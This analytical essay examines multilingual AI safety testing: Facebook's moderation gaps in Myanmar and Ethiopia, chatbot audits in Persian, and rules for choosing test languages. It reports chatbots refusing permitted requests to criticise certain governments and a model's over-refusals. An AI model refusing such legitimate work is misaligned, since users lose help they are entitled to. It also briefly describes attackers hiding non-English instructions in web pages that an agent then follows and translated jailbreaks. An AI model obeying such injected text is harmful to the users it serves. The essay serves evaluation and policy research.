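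The best-documented cases of harm to people come from social media, not chatbots. Facebook moderates posts with automated classifiers and human reviewers, much as AI developers use guardrail classifiers and graders. For years it operated in languages that few of its reviewers could read. The comparison is limited because Facebook spreads other people's posts to a large audience, while a chatbot writes its own answers, usually for one person.

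### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's military launched what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State. UN investigators documented rape and the murder of children, and found genocidal intent. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) collects examples of Facebook posts from the years beforehand, many of which described the Rohingya as dogs or invaders. Some came from senior officers. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, traces the military's role in the hate speech through 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017.

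Facebook had very few people who could read these posts. Most of the known figures come from Reuters' August 2018 investigation, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, and from *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, which Warofka (2018) wrote for Facebook.

| Date | Reviewers for Burmese | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | Facebook staff messages that Reuters obtained |
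| Early 2015 | 2 | The same messages |
| April 2018 | 5 | A book by two journalists, which Amnesty International cites |
| June 2018 | About 60, in an outsourced team | People who spoke to Reuters |
| November 2018 | 99 | Facebook |

The two figures for mid-2018 are hard to reconcile, unless the book's figure covers only Facebook's own employees. In June 2018, Facebook told US legislators that it had added "dozens" of Burmese reviewers over two years. Even 99 reviewers would have meant only one for about every 180,000 of Myanmar's 18 million users.

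Facebook's automated systems also had trouble detecting hate speech in Burmese. Most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a font that encodes Burmese letters differently from Unicode, the international standard, and a company official acknowledged to Reuters that this made slurs hard to identify. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before a user reported it. Warofka reports that the share had risen to 63% by the third quarter of 2018. Facebook was therefore able to improve its detection substantially within a year once it worked on the problem.

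How much of the violence resulted from this gap is much less certain. The UN's fact-finding mission had "no doubt" that hate speech, including on Facebook, had contributed significantly to a climate that made people more receptive to calls for violence. Its chairman told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). But the mission also asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence, which suggests that it didn't consider the question settled. BSR (2018), a non-profit that Facebook paid to assess its effect in Myanmar, cautioned that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood.

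It is unclear how much Facebook contributed to the violence against the Rohingya. The authorities had discriminated against them for decades before Facebook arrived. When deadly riots broke out in Rakhine in 2012, about 1% of the population used the internet, and the International Crisis Group doubted at the time that online posts had been decisive. The 2017 operations were a military campaign that the army could have carried out without Facebook. Amnesty cites a study of the Rwandan genocide which found 65% to 77% more killings in villages that could receive a hate radio station than in those that couldn't, but it cites no similar comparison for Facebook in Myanmar. The moderation gap probably made the hatred more widespread and more respectable, but nobody can say how many people would have lived if Facebook had hired 99 reviewers in 2014.

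A test in Burmese would almost certainly have caught the problem with little effort. In March 2022, the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements to Facebook in Burmese containing hate speech against the Rohingya, all taken from the UN mission's reports. Facebook approved all eight, although it had already hired its reviewers and banned the military from the platform.

But Facebook had plenty of warnings. In July 2014, a false rumour on Facebook helped set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people, and the authorities blocked the site. Users were also, in effect, testing its moderation every day by reporting posts. One Rohingya man told Amnesty International that he had reported hateful content more than 100 times since 2014 without result. The UN mission itself reported a post about a human rights defender, under which commenters were calling for the person's death.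 Facebook replied to each of the mission's four reports that the post broke no rule. The company took it down weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact.

Some of these rejections may have come from reviewers who couldn't read Burmese, in which case language was still the underlying problem. But a test result would have gone to a company that was already ignoring the same information from its users, so Myanmar most clearly lacked someone to fix the failures.

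Amnesty argues that the main problem was Facebook's ranking system, rather than language or staffing. Facebook ranked posts by how much engagement it expected them to get, which favoured inflammatory ones, and an employee wrote internally in 2019 that these mechanics were a significant reason why hate speech flourished. Ranking posts this way would have the same effect in any language, but Amnesty's argument seems compatible with the language explanation, since a system that promotes hateful posts presumably does more damage where no moderator can read them and take them down.

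*A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), an audit by Human Rights Myanmar, makes the language explanation look less complete. Between August 2025 and July 2026, researchers found 232 Facebook posts that they judged serious enough to justify restriction under international human rights law. They monitored each post for a month, then reported those still online.

| Stage | Posts still online |
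|---|---|
| When found | 232 |
| After one month | 100 |
| After the researchers' reports | 97 |
| After their appeals | 84 |

More than half of the posts disappeared without any action by the researchers, a big change from 2014, although some of their creators may have deleted them. But Facebook accepted only 3 of the 100 reports. Many rejections came at strikingly regular intervals, and Human Rights Myanmar says the system may have automatically rejected reports that had waited too long. It also points to the looser moderation policy that Facebook adopted worldwide after Donald Trump returned to office.

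Neither explanation is specific to Burmese. The researchers didn't run the same exercise in English, so reports of comparable English posts may fare just as badly. The sample also isn't representative, and it leaves out the most dangerous posts, which the researchers reported immediately for safety reasons. Only about 1% of the remaining posts openly incited violence, while 75% used slurs or mockery, so a Burmese test made up of explicit threats would have missed most of what the researchers found.

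### Facebook in Ethiopia

Three years after the violence in Myanmar, war broke out in northern Ethiopia between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). According to Amnesty International (2023), documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, show that in June 2020, a few months before the war, staff found "significant gaps" in the data they used to spot harmful content in the most at-risk countries, including Ethiopia. Facebook had no hate-speech classifier for Ethiopia that year, and its automatic removal system couldn't read the local script.

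The company then added languages one at a time. In June 2021, Facebook (2021) said it could detect hate speech automatically in Amharic and Oromo, had hired more native speakers of Amharic, Oromo and Somali as reviewers, and had "the capacity" to review Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray. That November, a year into the war, *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (Ndegwa and Smith, 2021) listed human review in all four languages but automatic detection still only in Amharic and Oromo. Crisis Group reports that other leaked documents described detection as inadequate even in those two. When Crisis Group did its analysis, Meta, Facebook's parent company, operated in more than 110 languages and moderated content in 70, and it usually added new ones during a crisis.

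Meta's own figures are much better, but they leave out the hate speech it missed. Between May and October 2021, it acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia, and it had found about 98% of them before anyone reported them. If people post 1,000 hateful messages, the classifier finds 98, and reviewers remove two more after complaints, the company can correctly report a rate of 98% even though 900 messages are still online. Rejecting more complaints would raise the rate further. The improvement from 13% to 63% in Myanmar has the same weakness, though the rise was large enough that detection probably did get better.

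The harm to individuals is easier to trace here than in Myanmar. In late 2021, a group of men killed Meareg Amare after Facebook posts gave his name, photograph, workplace and home address and accused him of supporting the TPLF and stealing money. His family denied the accusations. His son believes the posts contributed to the killing, and Amnesty International's *Meta failure contributed to abuses against Tigray Ethiopia* (2023) quotes him as saying he had known they would be "a death sentence". Because readers could use the posts to find Meareg, the link to his death is more direct than it would be from a general climate of hatred, but the evidence for it is still the sequence of events and the family's account.

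In *2nd Petitioner's Supporting Affidavit to the Petition*, Fisseha Tekle (2022), who investigated abuses in Ethiopia for Amnesty, describes a case that did not end in violence. From May 2020, accounts with as many as 220,000 followers posted that Tekle was a Tigrayan agent, and commenters added threats. Tekle, who grew up in Addis Ababa and isn't Tigrayan, says it is no longer safe to go home. These are sworn allegations in a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on them.

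A language test probably would not have prevented either case. By the time of Amare's death, Meta had Amharic-speaking reviewers and an Amharic classifier, and it had placed Ethiopia in its highest risk category two years earlier. If the posts were in Amharic, the company had the means to read them. Meta's treatment of Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, is even harder to explain by language. Meta removed one of his posts, which urged citizens to "bury" the Tigrayan forces, but a July 2021 post that described the rebels as weeds was still online in October 2023. Newspapers abroad had reported on that post in English, so Meta appears to have left it up deliberately or through neglect.

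For the period before the war, the language explanation is stronger. A company that has no classifier for a country and can't process its script will miss hateful posts, whatever its policies are. Testing would have confirmed this, but the staff who reviewed the data in June 2020 had already found the gaps. As in Myanmar, the people doing the killing had their own reasons. Fewer than 10% of Ethiopians used Facebook. But an Ethiopian digital rights advocate told Amnesty International that journalists relied on it for information, so posts could reach people who didn't use it.

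Evidence from both countries also suggests that testing in a language isn't enough to protect its speakers. Rohingya refugees described posts in Burmese, the majority's language, and an Ethiopian journalist told Amnesty that activists had used Facebook to popularise Amharic terms for demonising other groups. Tigrinya speakers in Addis Ababa therefore depended on how well Facebook moderated Amharic. User-weighted coverage would miss this, because it counts the people who write in a language but not the people they write about. Similarly, if a chatbot will write propaganda against a minority in the majority's language, testing it in the minority's language won't reveal that.

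Burmese, Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya are all missing from AILuminate's text test, the safety institutes' joint exercise and Anthropic's harmful-request tests. The gap may matter in practice, because OpenAI's moderation filter did badly in Burmese.

### Audits of chatbots

In July 2026, news spread that popular chatbots handled antisemitism worse in Persian than in English. The source was *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), a press release from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The full report, *Lost in Translation*, is unrelated to the similarly titled study, mentioned earlier, of how harms carry across languages.

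ADL researchers wrote eight prompts about the war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February, including questions such as whether Americans were dying for Israel. Some prompts contained slurs familiar in Iran. Between 9 and 30 March, the researchers put each prompt to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok ten times in English and ten times in Persian. That makes 640 answers, but the report gives the total as 800, which would fit ten prompts. Gemini translated the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker checked 20 of them. The researchers used GPT-4.1's summaries of the answers as a starting point, then read all the answers themselves.

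They concluded that every model did worse in Persian. Asked in English whether recent American behaviour had been "Jewlike", Gemini identified the word as an antisemitic trope. In Persian, it mostly discussed national interests and military strategy. In its English answers, Grok firmly rejected the claim that Trump was a puppet of the Jews, but in one Persian answer it said that he wasn't a puppet "in the strictest sense".

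The report gives no failure rates, so readers cannot tell whether the models failed in most of the Persian answers or in a striking minority. The researchers also compared original English with machine-translated Persian, and translation can weaken a firm sentence. Some of their judgements depend on a definition of antisemitism that they describe as Western. The Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common insult, and the ADL acknowledges that a native speaker grading the answers might therefore not notice when a model failed to object to it.

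ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links to sources, and its Persian answers contained none. This is the most solid finding because the count doesn't depend on translation or on how antisemitism is defined. Gemini's Persian answers described American involvement in a war with Iran as a future possibility after it had already begun.

The ADL says it isn't clear why. One plausible explanation is that some of the chatbots searched the web when asked in English but answered from memory when asked in Persian. Grok's Persian answers did mention the 2026 war, so chatbots could have current information when answering in Persian. If this explanation is right, developers could fix the problem by changing a product setting, without any safety training in Persian. The researchers also found that models misrepresented their sources in English as well as Persian, and that Grok cited X accounts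 with no apparent expertise, including one belonging to a *Star Trek* fan.

An ordinary safety suite in Persian would have missed nearly all of this. The joint exercise did include Persian (listed as Farsi), but its prompts covered subjects such as privacy and crime. A model could refuse them all and still tell someone in Tehran that the war was hypothetical. To find that failure, a tester would have to ask the same factual questions in both languages and compare the answers. This requires a Persian speaker but no special safety expertise.

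AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a second audit from the same month, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The audit found that major AI systems were more likely to refuse requests to criticise restrictive governments, a failure that doesn't seem to depend on the language of the request. Claude, for example, agreed to write a pamphlet criticising Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one criticising Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

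An English speaker who asks for a pamphlet about the Thai king presumably gets the same refusal, so asking in English is no advantage. Thai, Saudi and Chinese users probably lose the most, because they have the most reason to ask. Even an English test would expose the problem if it asked about a few foreign leaders. A developer might defend the refusals as keeping users out of prison, since insulting the royal family is a crime in Thailand, but that defence is weaker when the user is in London.

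Both audits deal with political speech. An audit of how chatbots respond in Persian or Thai to someone thinking about suicide would give more direct evidence of whether people come to harm.

### Why harms go unrecorded

The most prominent claims that chatbots have harmed people come from the United States. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. The company says it has strong protections for young people.

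Most of the conversations behind these cases were presumably in English, the language that developers test most. This is probably because American families can find lawyers who take such cases, reporters who can read the chat logs, and state officials with the power to investigate a company based in their own country. The court record is therefore weak evidence that English is among the most dangerous languages in which to use a chatbot.

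The Ethiopian case shows how much harder this is elsewhere. Amare's son, Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, took Meta to court in Nairobi in December 2022. Meta argued that it didn't operate in Kenya and that any claim belonged in the American courts, according to Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case*. The High Court rejected this argument in April 2025, after more than two years spent deciding which country's courts could hear the case. It didn't address whether Meta was responsible for anything. The Chief Justice still had to appoint judges, and Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025).

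Even the evidence about Ethiopia and Myanmar reached the public largely through institutions that work in English. Haugen gave the internal documents to the US Congress, and a British news agency counted the Burmese reviewers. The atrocities in both countries were also among the worst of the decade, and a smaller harm, such as a chatbot giving one Oromo speaker the wrong dose of a medicine, will not prompt a UN mission.

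Incident databases that rely on news coverage inherit the same bias. OECD's *ADL Uncovers Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias in Major AI Models* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is about an earlier ADL study and lists an article from the Israeli newspaper *Israel Hayom*. The entry depended on an organisation studying the problem and a newspaper covering the study. One entry can't show how strongly such databases favour English, but a failure that no newsroom covers is unlikely to appear in a database that relies on news coverage.

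Monitoring of harm can also decline while the harm continues. Many groups in Myanmar monitored hate speech online between 2015 and 2020. Human Rights Myanmar reports that after the 2021 coup, some of these groups closed or changed priorities and funding declined, leaving little independent evidence. Someone counting published reports might have concluded that the problem was fading.

A lack of recorded harms can be weak evidence of safety, as a rough calculation with invented percentages shows. Suppose a harm is recorded only if the victim connects it to the chatbot, tells someone, and finds an organisation or journalist willing to investigate, and the account then reaches a database or regulator. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of happening, 41% of harms are recorded. If each has a 50% chance, only 6% are. If ten people come to serious harm in each of two languages, the chance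 that no case is recorded is about 0.5% in a language with the higher rate and 52% in one with the lower rate. If the real rates differ this much between English and Amharic, an empty record would be reassuring in English but nearly worthless in Amharic.

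## Ways to choose test languages deliberately

A lack of recorded harm in a language is only weak evidence that no harm occurs, so developers need another way to decide which languages to test. Several rules are available, and they can lead to different choices even when applied to the same figures.

Suppose a developer can thoroughly test only one more language and has three candidates, and suppose each user makes one risky request.

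| Language | Users | Harmful response rate | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 million | 1% | 200,000 |
| Y | 5 million | 6% | 300,000 |
| Z | 0.5 million | 15% | 75,000 |

### Five rules for one slot

**Most users.** Under this rule, X gets the slot because it has the most users. The developer already knows how many people write in each language, so it can apply the rule today, and no other choice would raise user-weighted coverage as much. The main objection is that the rule ignores how often the model fails in each language, and it may fail least in X.

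**Most expected harm.** Multiplying users by the failure rate puts Y first. This would be the obvious rule if all harmful answers were equally bad, but they aren't. The Frontier Model Forum points out that in a country with weak controls on biological materials, an answer that looks low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help. The developer should also count only the harm that a test would help prevent. If Y closely resembles a language already in the suite, and fixes made there would remove four-fifths of Y's failures, a Y test could help prevent only the remaining 60,000 harmful answers. X would then be the better choice, unless the fixes carry over to X too.

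A developer could **test the languages of the worst-off speakers first**. A speaker of Z who makes a risky request is 15 times as likely to get a harmful answer as a speaker of X, and may have fewer other places to ask, so Z's speakers have a strong claim on the developer's attention. But testing Z could prevent at most 75,000 harmful answers, a quarter of the number in Y. Applied strictly, the rule would also put a language with 500 users and a 16% failure rate ahead of Z.

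A developer could express all three rules with one score, users × (failure rate)^k, where k sets how much extra weight goes to people at high risk. With k = 0 only the number of users counts, with k = 1 the score is expected harm, and a large k favours the worst-off. In this example Y comes first for any k between about 0.8 and 2.5, so a developer could give the worst-off a good deal of extra weight and still choose Y.

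**Threat-based choice.** Under this rule, the developer looks for languages in which safeguards are weak but answers are still usable, because attackers needn't speak the language they use. Z would qualify if the model writes it well, but a language with hardly any users and a 30% failure rate would come before all three. The Forum also describes attackers hiding instructions in non-English text on a web page, which an AI agent working for an English speaker then reads and follows. The main objection is that attackers can switch to the next weak language once the developer has fixed Z, so a single slot adds little protection.

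A **minimum floor** gives every supported language a small test before any language gets a large one. A small test is enough to find gross failures. If the model fails 5% of the time, 100 prompts will reveal at least one failure 99.4% of the time, and a filter that missed everything, as OpenAI's did in Burmese, would be obvious. If two speakers each spent five minutes on every answer at 25 dollars an hour, the wages would be about 420 dollars per language, or under 17,000 dollars for 40 languages, although recruiting could cost more. A model that passes all 100 prompts could still plausibly have a failure rate of up to about 3%, yet the developer might advertise the language as tested. The developer also decides which languages it "supports", so it can reduce the testing required by shortening the list.

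### Why small samples come first

Nobody would know the failure rates in the table before testing. A developer needs at least rough estimates of them to apply the rules based on expected harm or the worst-off, so it has to run a small pilot in each candidate language. That pilot is much like a floor, which is a good reason to start with a floor whatever rule comes next.

A small pilot can still rank the languages wrongly. With 100 prompts in each language, the developer would find the highest failure rate in Z more than 95% of the time. But it would wrongly rank X above Y on expected harm about 27% of the time, because a single extra failure in X adds 200,000 to its estimated harm. With 1,000 prompts per language, the chance of that mistake falls below 10%.

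Grading errors can distort the results more than a small sample can. Suppose an automatic grader catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 7% of safe ones, the rate Tasawong and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3. X would appear to have a failure rate of about 8% and 1.6 million harmful answers, compared with about 630,000 in Y, and testing more prompts would not correct this. False alarms therefore push an expected-harm rule towards the biggest languages. Speakers could remove most of the error by reading only the flagged answers, about 41 of the 300 in the pilot, but if a worse grader had missed harmful answers, this check wouldn't find them.

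### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

In July 2026, the Forum suggested combining several of these rules for tests of dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber capabilities. Since no developer can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, it proposed three tiers:

- Full testing for a set of high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources.
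- Basic testing for additional languages.
- A minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, along with targeted research funding.

Two developers could both follow the Forum's advice and end up with very different lists, because the Forum doesn't say how many languages belong in each tier, how to weigh the criteria or what the floor should contain. Bengali could go in the top tier because it has so many speakers or in the bottom tier because it is low-resource. Using available resources as a criterion also favours languages that are already easy to test, as the African readiness report's criteria did.

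The Forum wants jailbreak and other adversarial tests to cover more languages, because an attacker can use any language "even where ordinary usage is limited". This seems right. A language with 2,000 users may not need a full test of the everyday advice a model gives in it, but an attacker could still choose it.

Finding people to do the testing is harder. The Forum wants native speakers to write the attacks, and suggests varying the language, the cultural context and the attacker's fluency or expertise together. With 40 languages and only two settings for each of the other two factors, there are already 160 combinations. Few teams could find native speakers with the right technical knowledge for all of them.

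A developer could cover part of the gap with machine-translated prompts. Many attackers would presumably use machine translation too, so clumsy translations are a fairly realistic test of their attacks. The same prompts would be a poor test of how well the model treats ordinary Bengali speakers, who don't write like that.

### Making the chosen tests worth running

Choosing a language for testing achieves little if the test in that language is bad. Mustafa and Wu propose six principles for multilingual safety benchmarks, some of which take far more resources to follow than others.

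Reporting results separately for each language takes almost no extra work once the results exist. Measuring wrongful refusals requires a set of harmless prompts, which shouldn't take more effort to produce than the harmful ones. Yet only five of the 27 safety benchmarks reviewed measured wrongful refusals systematically.

Mustafa and Wu's other principles take more people to carry out. They say benchmarks should include a minimum amount of text that speakers wrote themselves, use categories of harm that local communities helped to define or check, and cover dialects and mixed languages. For *BengaliMoralBench*, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items by hand. Mustafa and Wu also want tests to resemble real use, in which most messages are harmless and some people try to get past the safeguards. S-Eval is the only benchmark in their review reported to have been validated in a production system.

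They don't say how much native-written text is enough. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown to what extent better benchmarks make products safer. These gaps make it hard to insist that a developer follow all six principles in 40 languages, but developers should still follow the cheap ones.

### Who has to do any of this

Developers are free to ignore the Forum's tiers and Mustafa and Wu's principles. Many of the largest developers have gone a little further than such advice and made a public pledge. On 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, India's technology minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a voluntary agreement in two parts.

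The part about languages is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), India's technology ministry said that companies and governments would work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise that support evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts", while keeping "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods.

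The ministry described the aim as ensuring the "effectiveness" of AI systems across languages, which is broader than safety and may be easier to achieve. A company could publish a Hindi exam score and reasonably claim progress without checking whether its model helps fraudsters in Hindi.

In the other part of the agreement, companies promise that before the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, they will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, according to *The Big Picture* (2026) by The Asia Group, a consultancy. These findings could help with choosing test languages if companies include the languages people write in. But the focus is on economic use, so companies may report jobs and industries instead.

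The Asia Group lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere as participants, along with four Indian developers: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The list in TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* leaves out Amazon and Cohere. Neither list includes xAI, whose Grok models did badly in Zhang and colleagues' tests, or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

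No company appears to have published a progress report on the language pledge. The Asia Group mentions that Anthropic is doing related work with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, on locally relevant evaluations. But after the summit, Anthropic switched from separate harmful response rates for each language to pooled ones, and the ministry's description of the pledge doesn't rule that out.

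Companies are expected to report progress on this pledge through channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), which is voluntary and was under revision in March. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) of the Brookings Institution reviewed the first round of reports and found that the framework's flexibility made them hard to compare. The pledge is also voluntary and its methods are flexible, so a Bengali speaker is unlikely to learn much from these reports alone.

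Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), who work for civil-society and academic groups, are more positive in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. They call the pledge a "massive step forward" but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities that helped with testing what has improved. They also want independent researchers to be able to test models without facing legal threats. This last change might do the most for neglected languages, because a university in Dhaka or Kano could then test a model in a local language without waiting for the developer to prioritize it.

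In November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, made another pledge by signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, and agreed to create a public repository and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The declaration doesn't mention test languages, but the standard format could include a field for the language of each test, which would make gaps like Anthropic's and OpenAI's easier to see.

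Binding duties come from legislation such as the European Union's AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale damage. The European Commission presents the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) as a way for those providers to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, so a company can choose another way to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the think tank BISI.

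A duty to look for systemic risks gives a company some reason to test translated attacks, since researchers have known about them for years. A company that tested its cyber safeguards only in English could have trouble justifying that choice. The duty seems less suited to harms that happen to one person at a time, such as a wrong dose given to a Maltese speaker, even if many people are harmed this way.

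The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert scientific review discussed in BISI's briefing, offers evidence that a regulator could use to justify a language requirement. It finds that performance declines in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and the Frontier Model Forum cites it as identifying multilingual safety as an underdeveloped area of research. The report itself imposes no duties and, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, makes no specific policy recommendations, so someone would still have to write the requirement.

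### What wider testing could cost

Testing more languages leaves less money for testing each one in depth. Suppose there is enough money for speakers to read 2,000 answers, and the model fails 1% of the time. In one language, they would find about 20 failures, perhaps enough to see a pattern. If the answers were split evenly across 20 languages, they would find about one failure in each.

The depth of a test can greatly affect its results. Mustafa and Wu report that attacks from FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark built around local values, succeeded against ChatGPT 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese benchmarks. Part of the difference comes from a stricter definition of failure, since FLAMES also tests for values such as harmony. But a developer who ran only one of the simpler tests could truthfully say it had covered Chinese, with little idea of what it had missed.

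Developers can reduce this conflict by searching thoroughly for failures in a few languages, then rerunning the prompts that caused them in all the others. For example, Anthropic could have taken a few dozen of the harder English prompts that exposed Sonnet 4.5's over-refusal and, with little effort, translated them into Korean and Hindi.

That plan relies on translation, which can give false assurance. Mustafa and Wu report that LinguaSafe's Bengali translations had an error rate of 71% before careful revision and 12% afterwards. The Forum adds that the English originals of old test prompts may have been in a model's training data, so the model might do well on the translations without being any safer. A translated health test may also omit tuberculosis, which Bhatia and colleagues point out is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West.

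These are good reasons to distrust a pass on a translated test, but weaker reasons to ignore a failure. If a Bengali speaker confirms that the prompt makes sense and the answer is dangerous, the developer has something to fix, no matter how the prompt was written. A translated test is therefore worth running as long as nobody reports a pass as proof that the model is safe in Bengali.

A strict testing requirement could also harm the people it is meant to protect. If developers may only support languages they have tested, the easiest way to comply is to drop small languages. Suppose the 500,000 speakers of Z each ask one risky question and 100 harmless ones. Withdrawing the chatbot would prevent up to 75,000 harmful answers, but it would also remove the replies to 50 million harmless questions. Even if only a fifth of those replies were useful, speakers would lose 10 million useful answers.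 These totals aren't enough to decide whether withdrawal is better, because one harmful answer could kill someone while most useful ones save a few minutes, though some of the lost answers would also have been about medicines.

Withdrawing support for Z might not remove the danger. Some speakers of Z would switch to a language they read badly, or to an open model with weaker safeguards. Attackers could keep using Z unless the developer also stopped the model from responding to it, which is harder than removing it from a list of supported languages.

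A developer could instead keep the service running and tell people, in Z, that nobody has tested it properly. For a few subjects, such as overdoses and suicide, the developer could show a fixed message written by a Z speaker, with local emergency numbers, until it had run a real test. The model would still have to recognise those subjects in Z, and a small pilot could first check whether it does.
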